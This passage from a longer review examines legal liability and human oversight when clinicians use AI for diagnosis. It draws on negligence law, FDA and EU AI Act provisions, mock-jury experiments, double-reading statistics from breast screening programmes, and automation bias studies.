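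Berz argues that when the possible harm is grave, the lack of a discernible reason for the output may itself create a duty to investigate further. This is Berz's own proposal, and the article cites no case that establishes it. The duty makes good sense for a recommendation to operate, because a biopsy or another scan can settle the matter first. It is harder to apply to screening. Missing a cancer is grave, but a service cannot offer an ultrasound to every woman the software did not flag. Berz acknowledges that the law does not require people to give up a beneficial practice to remove a very small risk. For the unflagged women, the duty could at most mean that someone reads the mammogram properly.

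Berz adds that relying on an inscrutable output is reasonable if ordinary methods, such as a physical examination, a scan or a laboratory test, independently confirm it. For example, a biopsy might find cancer in the spot the software flagged. The clinician is then acting on the biopsy, and has used the software only to decide where to put the needle. The flag is still useful for that, so a lack of explanation need not stop her from using it.

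### Whether better machines will make deference compulsory

By contrast, Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau predicted in a 2019 law review article, which Berz quotes, that malpractice law will require doctors to use machines for some kinds of diagnosis once the machines are demonstrably better than human diagnosticians. This could happen in England under *Bolitho*. If good trials show that a system finds more cancers than human readers do, with no more false alarms, a doctor who leaves it switched off exposes her patients to an avoidable risk. It then becomes harder to call her practice logical just because some colleagues do the same.

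They predicted this and considered it dangerous. As Price and colleagues summarise the argument, doctors who risk a lawsuit whenever they reject a machine's advice may defer to it until they lose their own skills. If the machine then becomes less accurate because patients or equipment have changed, nobody will be able to correct its errors. Price and colleagues think this unlikely in the foreseeable future, partly because the respectable minority rule protects doctors who keep to older methods. They also doubt that courts would ever require blind deference. No court would expect a doctor to give a pregnant woman a large dose of thalidomide for mild nausea because software recommended it.

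Berz replies that a system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor with a particular patient, and that a claimant would have to show that it did. This asks too much of the claimant, because courts don't require such proof for NICE guidelines, which also rest on average results. They expect doctors to follow the guidelines or explain why they didn't, without proof that the guideline would have done better than a particular doctor's judgement. If a guideline recommended that clinicians use an AI in a certain way, it is hard to see why courts would treat it differently.

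A clinician can have a duty to use a system without having a duty to agree with it. Even a system that outperformed every reader in the country could be wrong about most of the women it flagged, because cancer is so rare among women screened. A reader who recalled all of them would be doing her job badly, even though she was deferring to a system that outperformed her. The prediction by Froomkin and colleagues is plausible if it means that readers will have to seriously consider what the system found, but it does not support a rule that they must accept each output.

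### What regulators and professional bodies require

American device law regulates some clinical software less if clinicians can check its recommendations. Since 2016, some programs that support clinical decisions have not counted as medical devices, so they are free from FDA oversight. To qualify, a program must let a professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them. It must also meet three other conditions, one of which excludes any program that analyses medical images. Software that analyses mammograms is therefore a device, however well its output is explained. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance issued on 29 January 2026, gives a contrasting example of a program that uses a woman's family history, earlier mammogram results and BRCA1 status to suggest that her doctor consider more frequent mammograms. This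 program is not a device if it meets all four conditions.

The FDA's guidance recommends that developers describe in plain language what the program is for, what information it needs, how they built it, what data they used and how well it did in clinical studies. The program should also flag missing or unexpected patient data. Most of this concerns the program's input and past performance rather than the reasons for a particular result. The FDA adds that it helps to understand how the program applied its logic to the patient, but lets developers meet the condition in other ways.

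The FDA does not think professionals can review the basis for a recommendation when they have to act urgently. According to the National Law Review, the 2026 guidance dropped most of the wording that automatically classified software for urgent decisions as a device, but the FDA still considers time pressure and the degree of automation when it judges whether independent review is possible.

None of this sets how much a doctor must check. The condition applies to what a developer intends its product to make possible, so a doctor who never opens the supporting material does not break it. The guidance is also not binding, even on developers.

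The European Union's AI Act comes closer to regulating the check itself. It classes AI medical devices as high-risk if an outside body has to assess them before sale. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard the output or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These organisations must also monitor the systems and keep their automatic logs for at least six months.

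These duties do not yet bind a hospital that uses AI to read mammograms. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety legislation, such as medical devices, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) and National Law Review. Other high-risk systems have until 2 December 2027. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) confirms that the new dates apply to the organisations that use these systems as well as their makers. The duties on medical devices may also be reduced, because the political agreement in May included a way to limit the Act's requirements where device law already covers similar ground, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026). Hospitals must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI.

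Articles 14 and 26 set out who must be able to check an AI output and who must equip them to do so, but they do not specify how long a clinician should look or which cases need a second opinion. The Act does set an amount of checking for one use outside medicine, remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a public place. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. The Act has no equivalent rule for medicine, although double reading provides much the same check.

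Professional guidance also tends to assign responsibility for AI outputs without describing how to check them. Medical Protection, which supports doctors and dentists facing legal claims, has a framework under which a clinician supervises, validates and signs off AI outputs. The signature identifies who will answer for a mistake, but it doesn't show how long they spent on the image. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, expects them to keep records and to tell patients when a diagnosis is uncertain. Those duties affect what a clinician writes and says after checking more than how they check.

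The English breast screening guidance is more concrete because the programme wrote it for a particular task that people were already doing. It includes rules on identity checks, reasons for recall and the number of cases a reader should report each year.

### How mock jurors judge a radiologist who disagrees with an AI

Most malpractice claims settle out of court, and those that reach a jury can take years, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to consider two lawsuits against radiologists. One had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and the other an abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality,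 and whether participants learned how often the AI made mistakes.

In the brain case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when nobody mentioned AI. Half sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it. The radiologist had made the same mistake each time, so the AI's correct answer made her look more at fault.

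Participants judged radiologists less harshly when told the AI's error rate. When the AI had also missed the bleeding, the proportion siding with the patient fell from a half to a third once participants learned what share of the AI's negative results were wrong. Bernstein says that people who know AI makes mistakes are also more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it. Error rates matter in court because jurors see an unrepresentative sample of disagreements. A radiologist may correctly dismiss dozens of false flags without being sued, and the jury sees only the flag that turned out to be right. Without an error rate, jurors may assume that the others were right too.

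In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, the same research group then tested whether it matters how the radiologist works. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. An AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received a drug that breaks up blood clots and suffered irreversible brain damage. Half the participants, chosen at random, read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The others read that she had interpreted it once without the AI and again with it.

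In the single-reading group, 106 of 142 people (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) in the double-reading group. The difference of 22 percentage points is large and very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0002). The study was published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

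The radiologist in the double-reading group differed in having looked twice and in having formed an opinion before seeing the AI's result. The experiment cannot show which of these influenced the jurors. It also cannot show that reading twice is safer, since she missed the bleeding both times and the patient suffered the same harm. It does suggest that ordinary people care about how a radiologist checked as well as whether she was right, and how she checked is also supposed to matter in negligence law.

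Participants in both studies read short summaries, heard no rival experts and did not discuss the case with other jurors, so the percentages do not predict how often radiologists would lose in court. Radiologists may respond to the risk anyway. Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that the legal risk of disagreeing with AI gives radiologists an incentive to agree with it, and that patients then bear the burden of extra tests. As a rough estimate from the earlier figures, a reader who recalled everyone the software flagged would bring back about twice as many healthy women as one who matched the specificity of the readers in the randomised trial.

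Experiments on treatment decisions show a milder version of the same pattern. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) described a patient with ovarian cancer who was harmed after chemotherapy. They varied whether the AI had recommended the standard dose and whether the doctor had followed its advice. The participants were 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 doctors at German university hospitals. The study included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Participants rated whether other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

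| AI's advice and doctor's response | US public | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |

All three groups judged a doctor more harshly for rejecting advice to give the standard dose than for accepting it. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, accepting or rejecting the advice made little difference to their judgments. The American results match those of *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, an earlier study of 2,000 US adults. They count against the prediction by Price and colleagues that following non-standard advice is legally risky, at least if real jurors and experts think like the participants. But the differences are less than one point on a seven-point scale,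 and every average is above the midpoint. The researchers did not vary how much the doctor checked the advice, so the study does not show how much checking a doctor should do.

### Whether the task is one that clinicians can do

Many rules deal with the risk of AI errors by keeping a "clinician in the loop", who reviews each output before anyone acts on it. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, attribute this approach to the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization, and argue that it shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. Their example is an endocrinologist who sees a harmless cyst on a thyroid scan that an AI tool rates as highly suspicious. If she accepts the rating, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient, and accept the blame if the tool proves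 right. The mock-jury results suggest that she is right to worry about blame.

The objection is that the clinician cannot do what the rule assumes, because she has little time, can't see how the tool reached its result, and must catch its rare mistakes while caring for patients. *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh et al., 2026) argues that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce review to a cursory approval. One extra minute on each unflagged mammogram soon adds up to days of work. If a service requires that check but provides no time for it, its readers will skip it, and the rule will mainly determine whom to blame when a cancer turns up later.

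Clinicians seem to expect to be blamed for harm from an AI system. The article *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% of respondents thought the radiologist would bear legal responsibility for such harm, and another 41% favoured sharing that responsibility with the manufacturer. Sara Gerke, a legal scholar who ran six focus groups with surgeons in the United States and Europe, told Physicians Practice (2026) that liability currently tends to fall on providers rather than manufacturers.

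Defenders of human oversight can reply that the clinician need not carry the task alone. In a commentary, van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen accept that involving a clinician is not enough. According to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, they say she needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical way to intervene. The hospital controls most of these, since it chooses the product, sets the workload and decides whether she can call in a colleague. Berz similarly wants the institutions that approve and endorse a system to do more of the work of justifying its use, though the clinician remains answerable for the decision about her patient.

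Price and colleagues explain that under American law, a hospital is usually liable for the negligence of its employees, and sometimes for that of independent doctors whom it presents as its own. The hospital also has direct duties, such as choosing competent doctors and supervising them. A patient might argue that buying an AI system is like hiring a doctor, so the hospital should have looked into the system's record first. Price and colleagues found no reported decisions that applied these duties to AI.

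Sharing responsibility works best when someone has been careless. Duffourc and Gerke (2024), in *Decoding U.S. Tort Liability in Healthcare's Black-Box AI Era*, show that patients can be left without a legal remedy when nobody has. An opaque system may work as designed, and its maker may have followed every safety rule, yet its output can still injure someone. If the clinician also acted reasonably, the patient may be unable to trace the injury to anyone's fault. Berz suggests that compensation without proof of fault might suit some of these cases better than stretching the law of negligence. It would also remove a temptation for courts to find a clinician careless because she is the only person the patient can sue.

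The clinician will still have to do some of the checking. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) divides the oversight of medical AI between central bodies such as the FDA, the hospital, and the clinician, who presumably knows the patient. A hospital can test the software on its own machines and set aside time for reading, but it cannot know what this woman told the radiographer. So it is reasonable to expect the reader to check the input and the marked spot and consider what the woman reported, but not to discover during a busy clinic that the software performs badly on the hospital's new scanner.

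## How often human readers err and disagree

A court compares a reader with her competent colleagues, so it matters how often they misread mammograms. Their error rate also limits how well they can check an AI. Screening programmes have good figures on these errors because they record each reader's decision and later learn which women had cancer.

Disagreement, error and harm are different things, so the figures are easy to misread. Readers disagree when one wants to recall a woman and the other does not, but readers who agree can both be wrong. A reader makes an error when she misses a cancer that a competent reader should have seen, or recalls a woman for something plainly harmless. An error causes harm if it leaves the woman worse off, and many errors do not.

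### Half a million Norwegian women

Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 women in Norway's screening programme for two years after a mammogram. Every examination that either radiologist finds suspicious goes to a consensus meeting. These meetings covered about 50,000 examinations and led to the recall of 19,780 women, of whom 3,024 had cancer. There were also 911 interval cancers.

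One of the two radiologists had scored the mammogram as normal in 697 of the 3,024 cancers found at screening (23.0%). Because the other radiologist caught each of these, the average reader missed half of them, or about 11.5% of the cancers that the programme found. An earlier study of just over a million Norwegian screenings, *Screening-detected breast cancers*, reports that one reader missed almost the same proportion (23.6%). Most of those mammograms were on film, so digital images do not seem to have made readers agree much more often.

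Both radiologists had agreed on most of the interval cancers, scoring the mammogram as normal in 735 of the 911 cases (80.7%). The consensus meeting had discussed and dismissed 117 (12.8%), and the remaining 59 (6.5%) followed a recall that had ended without a cancer diagnosis.

A service that checks only disagreements will therefore miss most interval cancers. Of the 911 interval cancers in the Norwegian data, 117 were in women whom the meetings had dismissed. Even perfect decisions at those meetings would not have caught all 117, because some appeared somewhere other than the spot the radiologists had discussed. The dismissed women did face a higher risk, since about 1 in 260 had an interval cancer, compared with 1 in 600 of the women whom both readers had passed. But both readers had passed 14 times as many women, so most of the interval cancers were in that group.

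Martiniussen and colleagues suggest inviting dismissed women back after one year instead of two, which seems worth testing. Of the 27,008 women whom a meeting dismissed after a disagreement, 340 (1.3%) were diagnosed with cancer before or at the next screen. An extra screen might have found some of those cancers sooner, but it would also have meant many more mammograms and some more false alarms.

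The 59 cancers that followed a recall point to a weakness in the assessment after recall. In an earlier Norwegian review, which Martiniussen and colleagues cite, 42.9% of such cancers were at the same spot that had prompted the recall. In those cases, the readers had been right to recall the woman, but the assessment clinic had cleared her.

### Which interval cancers a reader could have seen

An interval cancer can occur without any reader error, because the screening mammogram may have shown no sign of it. In *Tumour growth rate and invasive interval cancer characteristics* (2025), Nanaa, Manavaki and colleagues reviewed the screening mammograms of 476 women from the east of England who later had an interval cancer. Even knowing where each cancer had appeared, the radiologists saw nothing there in 41% of cases. Another 29% showed something that looked benign, and 24.7% showed faint signs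 that did not justify a recall. Only 5.0% had an obviously suspicious feature that the original readers had missed.

Doctors diagnosed almost half of these cancers more than two years after the screen. Many were probably tiny at the time of the screen. Nanaa and colleagues used the growth rates of the visible cancers to estimate the earlier size of the invisible ones, and got a median of 1.7 mm.

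Other reviews found a higher share of clear misses. Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, classed 8 of 46 Norwegian interval cancers (17%) as obvious misses in women screened with tomosynthesis, which builds up a picture of the breast in thin slices. The paper also cites a systematic review in which the share ranged from 4% to 40%. *A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers* reports 12.9% in its own patients and about 20% across the UK programme.

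This wide range suggests that the answer depends heavily on the reviewers and their instructions. A reviewer who already knows where the cancer appeared will find it easier to see, and may call it obvious. The Dutch study *Frequency and survival of delayed breast cancer diagnosis* reduced this problem by having radiologists judge the earlier mammogram before they saw the later one. The radiologists also had to decide whether the woman should have been recalled at the time, a stricter test than whether the cancer was visible.

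If between 5% and 17% of the 911 Norwegian interval cancers were obvious misses, that would be about 46 to 155 cancers, or roughly one for every 3,000 to 10,000 women screened. This is a rough estimate because the programmes differ, but it suggests that checking every mammogram again after two people have read it would find very little. Someone who re-read 4,000 such mammograms a year might find anywhere from one obvious cancer a year to one every two or three years.

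### How often two readers disagree

*Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) gives the best recent figures on disagreement. It covers 401,682 women in CO-OPS, an English trial of reader fatigue, whose second reader did not know the first reader's decision. The two readers made the same recall decision for 93.6% of women at their first screen and 97.2% at later screens, when the readers usually had earlier mammograms to compare.

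These percentages are high partly because most mammograms are easy. Even two readers who never recalled anyone would agree 100% of the time. The 26,929 women whom at least one reader wanted to recall are a better test of agreement, and the two readers disagreed about 53% of them. The table combines first and later screens, and counts any cancer found at a screen, before the next one, or at the next one.

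| Readers' decisions | Women | Women with cancer | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wanted a recall | 12,667 | 3,251 | 26% |
| Only one wanted a recall | 14,262 | 680 | 4.8% |
| Neither wanted a recall | 374,753 | 2,925 | 0.8% |

A flag from only one reader was usually a false alarm, but a woman with one flag was still six times as likely to have cancer as a woman with none. The last row contains over 40% of the cancers. Many of those will have started growing after the screen, since the next screen was three years away, so the row does not show how many cancers the readers overlooked.

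Disagreement also depends on who is reading. Quinn and colleagues found that pairs of readers who both recalled many women agreed least often. Most of the extra women they recalled did not have cancer, and the two readers in a pair seem to have recalled different ones.

Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. Kappa is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *p* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance. At first screens, *p* was 93.6% and *c*, given how often each reader recalled women, was 83.3%, so kappa was about 0.62. At later screens, *p* rose to 97.2%, but *c* rose to 92.8% because readers recalled fewer women. Kappa was again about 0.62, although the readers disagreed less than half as often.

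Quinn and colleagues conclude that kappa is unsuitable for screening, where recalls are rare. It can even be higher for the group that readers disagree about more often. Readers disagreed about 9.9% of the women with cancer and 3.4% of the others, yet kappa was higher for the women with cancer. A kappa from a test set with many cancers is therefore a poor guide to agreement in a screening clinic.

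### What a second reader adds

The benefit of a second reader depends on what a service does when the readers disagree. *Double reading in breast cancer screening* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2020) therefore sorts the research by the version of double reading used. Programmes in the Netherlands and England show how much the handling of disagreements matters.

Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, studied 99,013 Dutch screens in which a woman was recalled if either radiologist wanted it, without arbitration. The first reader recalled 2,928 women and found 616 cancers. The second reader added 612 recalls, of which 82 were cancers and 530 were false alarms. This raised detection from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 women and false alarms from 23.4 to 28.7.

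English breast screening services use arbitration to settle disagreements between two readers. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2018) analysed a year of records on 805,206 women from 33 centres in the CO-OPS trial. The first reader wanted to recall 4.76% of the women, and at least one of the two readers wanted to recall 6.19%. After arbitration, the centres recalled 4.08%. They found 7,055 cancers, including 627 (8.9%) that only the second reader had flagged.

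The next table converts both sets of results to rates per 1,000 women. Some English figures are limits, because nobody knows how many cancers the arbitrators dismissed.

| Who decides on recall | Recalled | Cancers found | Recalled without cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, first reader alone | 29.6 | 6.2 | 23.4 |
| Netherlands, either reader | 35.8 | 7.0 | 28.7 |
| England, first reader alone | 47.6 | at least 8.0 | at most 39.6 |
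| England, either reader | 61.9 | at least 8.8 | at most 53.2 |
| England, after arbitration | 40.8 | 8.8 | 32.1 |

Under the Dutch rule, the second reader can only add recalls, so she may find more cancers but will also cause more false alarms. Under arbitration, she can also stop a recall, because her disagreement sends the first reader's flag to someone else for a decision. That is how England could find more cancers than the first readers did alone while recalling fewer women. Arbitrators decided against recalling about a third of the women whom at least one reader had flagged. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* reports that some centres also arbitrated cases that both readers wanted to recall, so not all of these were disagreements.

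Arbitration leads to some missed cancers, which the recall rate does not show. In the data that Quinn and colleagues analysed, at least one reader had flagged 3,931 women who had a cancer diagnosis by the end of the next screen. The services found only 3,539 of these cancers at the original screen, so arbitrators or assessment clinics must have cleared the other 392 women. Some of those women will have developed a new cancer later, so 392 is an upper limit on the cancers that a reader spotted and the service then dismissed.

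### The price of an extra cancer

In the Dutch series, 99,013 second reads led to the detection of 82 extra cancers, or one for about every 1,200 reads. In England, 805,206 second reads led to the detection of 627, or one for about every 1,280. At a minute per mammogram, a second reader works for 20 hours or more to find one cancer that the first reader missed.

The second read may still be cheap. Coolen and colleagues report that a Dutch screening examination cost €66 in 2014, and that radiologists accounted for less than 10% of it. If half of the radiologists' share paid for the second read, that read cost under €4,000 for each extra cancer it found. The programme also had to investigate between six and seven healthy women for each extra cancer.

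Double reading looks less productive in older research. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) estimate that it finds 37 extra cancers per 100,000 mammograms, or about one per 2,700 second reads. The estimate comes largely from studies of film mammography, which differed in how experienced the readers were and how disagreements were settled.

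All of these figures come from double reading. The first readers knew that a colleague would look at the same mammogram, and they might have read more carefully, or recalled more women, if they had been working alone. Coolen and colleagues acknowledge this, and Yee's *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?* reports that the CO-OPS researchers do too. The counts could therefore overstate or understate the benefit of a second reader. In 21 of the 33 English centres, the second reader could also look up the first reader's decision, which may have affected their own.

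Settling disagreements takes far fewer decisions per cancer found than reading every mammogram twice. Garnett (2011), in *Arbitration cancers*, audited an English service whose third readers arbitrated 5,635 cases. They recalled 27% of the women and found 128 cancers, or one for every 44 arbitrations. The Norwegian meetings found one for every 51 disagreements. But a service only learns where its readers disagree after two of them have read every mammogram.

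### Disagreement in other kinds of radiology

Screening readers make one narrow decision about images that are mostly normal, while a radiologist who reports a scan of an injured or ill patient has many more findings to get right. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) examined 46 studies of double reading outside screening and found rates of significant discrepancy from 0.4% to 22%.

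The lowest rate comes from a review of 1,081 emergency head scans, in which specialists found four clinically significant errors. The highest comes from a children's hospital, where specialists had major disagreements with 22% of the reports on 773 cases that other hospitals had referred to them. Referred cases tend to be difficult, and the studies also defined an important discrepancy differently, so a single discrepancy rate for radiology would mean very little.

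Most disagreements between readers did not affect treatment. In one study of 512 scans of patients with abdominal injuries, a second reader disagreed with 30% of the reports, but doctors changed the patient's care in 2.3% of cases. In another, radiologists at a cancer centre reread 143 body scans from other hospitals. They had major disagreements with 17% of the original reports, and treatment changed for 3% of the patients.

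A disagreement also does not show which reader was wrong. Geijer and Geijer note that many studies treated the specialist second reader as correct, so every disagreement counted as the first reader's error. A few studies could check disagreements against a final diagnosis. In those checks, the second opinion was the more accurate one in 84% of disagreements in a study of brain and spine scans, and in 90% at the children's hospital. A hospital that always sided with the specialist would therefore sometimes replace a correct report with a wrong one. In a French study of whole-body scans after serious accidents, the second readers missed injuries in 14 of 177 patients.

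Two readers working together can also miss many lung cancers. In a Dutch test with 100 chest X-rays, single readers detected 33% of the cancers with 92% specificity, while pairs detected 46% with 87% specificity. A second human opinion is therefore weak evidence that a chest X-ray is clear.

Geijer and Geijer cite a Norwegian survey of hospitals that double-read about a third of their examinations, which took up an estimated 20% to 25% of radiologists' working hours. They suggest reserving systematic double reading for high-risk types of examination, or having specialists do more of the first reads.

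### Second opinions in pathology

Pathologists, who often examine cells or tissue to settle what a scan could not, also disagree. Kuijpers, Visser and colleagues (2015), in *Improved cytodiagnostics and quality of patient care through double reading*, cite major disagreement rates of 2% to 28% for tissue samples, depending mainly on the organ. In their own study, experts who had not seen the first diagnoses reviewed 218 samples of loose cells, such as those a doctor draws out through a fine needle. The experts had a major disagreement with 12.8% of the diagnoses and a minor one with 27.1%. A major disagreement was a difference of at least two steps on a five-step scale from non-diagnostic to malignant, or one that affected the patient's care or prognosis.

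These were mostly difficult or suspicious samples, so the rates would be lower in routine work. Later tissue samples could settle only 22 of the 87 disagreements, and they supported the expert in 21. In the remaining case, both pathologists had missed a cancer of the lining of the lung.

Kuijpers and colleagues then looked for errors that had not prompted a second opinion. They gave the experts 100 samples for which later tissue had contradicted the original diagnosis, without revealing that diagnosis. The experts repeated the original diagnosis in 57 cases and reached the one the tissue supported in only 17. In the rest, they called the cells atypical or said the sample was inadequate.

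A second expert, working independently, agreed with a contradicted diagnosis more often than not. In some cases the needle may have missed the tumour, in which case rereading the slide could not have revealed it, much as rereading a scan cannot reveal an interval cancer that was not visible at screening. When two readers use the same image or slide, their agreement cannot correct for what that image or slide fails to show.

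### When an error harms the patient

A false alarm harms a woman through worry, extra tests and sometimes a needle biopsy. Of the 612 women whom the Dutch second readers added, 422 needed only further imaging. The other 190 had a biopsy, and 108 of them did not have cancer. For each extra cancer found, between one and two women without cancer had a biopsy.

Finding a cancer that would never have made the woman ill can also do harm, because she may have unnecessary surgery and other treatment. This is called overdiagnosis, and it is a particular concern with ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which the abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts. In *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening*, DCIS made up 30.5% of the cancers that only the second reader flagged, compared with 22.0% of the rest. The invasive cancers that only the second reader flagged were also smaller, averaging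 14.2 mm compared with 16.7 mm, and fewer had reached the lymph nodes.

Screening is meant to find small, low-grade cancers, but these are also the cancers most likely to be harmless. A count of the extra cancers found by double reading therefore cannot show how many patients benefited from early detection and how many were overdiagnosed. Interval cancers, which become apparent between screenings, provide some evidence. The European Commission estimates that double reading prevents 48 interval cancers per 100,000 mammograms, which suggests that many of the extra cancers would soon have become apparent anyway. This estimate rests on only three studies from the era of film mammography, and the Commission found no studies that measured deaths from breast cancer.

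The harm from a missed cancer is also hard to measure. Norwegian interval cancers had a median diameter of 19 mm, compared with 13 mm for cancers found at screening, and they had spread to the lymph nodes almost twice as often. Not all of the difference can be attributed to delay, because fast-growing cancers are more likely to appear between screens however well anyone reads the mammograms.

The cancers that readers should have caught may be among the slower-growing ones. Nanaa and colleagues estimated how long each visible interval cancer took to double in volume. The median was 448 days for the 24 that had looked suspicious at screening and 245 days for those that had looked benign. Slower growth gives a woman more time, but the median diameter of the 24 suspicious cancers still increased from 16 mm at screening to 24.5 mm at diagnosis.

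## Choosing whether the clinician reads before, with or after the AI

A second reader adds most when she forms her own opinion, and that can depend on when she learns what the first reader thought. Long before AI, screening programmes had to decide whether to show the second reader the first reader's decision. Services that use AI face a similar choice. They can show a reader the AI result from the start, only after she has recorded her own opinion, or only when it contradicts a decision that people have already made. They can also use the AI to select which mammograms a human reads.

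### What second readers do when they can see the first decision

English breast screening centres differ on whether the second reader can see the first reader's decision. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* used this difference to study whether second readers copy first readers, with data on 1,119,191 women at 43 centres. For about a third of the women, the second reader was blinded to the first reader's decision. At a woman's first screen, if the first reader wanted a recall, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time when the decision was visible and 69.8% when it was not. If the first reader had passed the mammogram, the second reader wanted a recall 2.3% of the time, whether or not the decision was visible.

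Second readers in England therefore seem to copy first readers' recalls but not their clearances. This matters because disagreement is the usual trigger for arbitration. Across all screens, second readers disagreed with 38.6% of first readers' recalls when blinded and 33.0% when not. If copying explains the whole gap, about 2,200 of the 39,407 women whom first readers recalled in the unblinded group missed arbitration because the second reader copied the recall.

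When the second reader was blinded, services recalled slightly fewer women (3.96% compared with 4.16%), and a higher proportion of those recalled had cancer (22.1% compared with 20.6%). They found about as many cancers. Blinding may not explain all of this, because first readers also recalled fewer women at these services, and they had no earlier decision to copy. The centres that blind may have better readers or different patients. But that doesn't easily explain the copying. If first readers at those centres were recalling only the more suspicious cases, second readers should have agreed with them more often, but they agreed less often.

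Blinding had a different effect in a Dutch programme that recalled every woman about whom the readers disagreed. According to the same paper, sensitivity there was 83.1% with blinding and 75.5% without it, but blinding also led to more recalls and more false alarms. Copying a colleague's recall changes nothing under the Dutch rule, because one reader's flag is enough. The lower sensitivity without blinding suggests that readers were holding back their own flags after a colleague had passed the mammogram. The harm from copying therefore depends on how the service handles disagreements.

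How much the second reader defers to the first also seems to depend on who reads first. In *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023) studied 83,265 examinations by 11 readers in north-east Scotland, where the second reader starts off blinded to the first opinion but can choose to see it. If two readers judge independently, they should agree equally often whichever of them reads first. These readers agreed more often when the more experienced one read first. The records did not show who had looked at the first opinion, so deference is only inferred from this pattern. Agreement had no clear link with the number of cancers found, but the study was too small to compare interval cancers between pairs of readers.

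### Reading with the AI's result in view

Showing the AI result from the start requires the least work because it adds no extra reading. The clinician checks whether she can accept what the software has marked, but her attention is already on the mark, and she never finds out what she would have thought without it.

In the best-known experiment on this, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists were shown AI suggestions, which the researchers had deliberately made wrong for some cases. In a later experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, once with AI marks and once without. The table shows the mammography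 results, as reported in AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*, and the results for brain scans on which the AI had marked something harmless.

| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right advice | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong advice | Harmless brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Same scans, with a false AI mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
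| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The mammography figures overstate the harm from wrong advice because they compare it with right advice, which presumably helped. The brain scan figures are better evidence of harm because they compare the same readers with and without the AI, but each group was tiny. In both, inexperienced readers appeared to be most at risk. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a similar pattern among 20 radiology residents judging written breast cases, where those with more advanced training were much less prone to automation bias (odds ratio 0.09). But experience is not a reliable safeguard, since very experienced radiologists still got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the advice was wrong.

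*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists gave up a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. The rate was low mainly because the AI was wrong in only 120 observations. If all 12 came from those 120, as the paper's definition of harm implies, pathologists made this mistake in 10% of the cases where the AI was wrong. A service whose software does worse on its own patients could not expect the same 0.2%.

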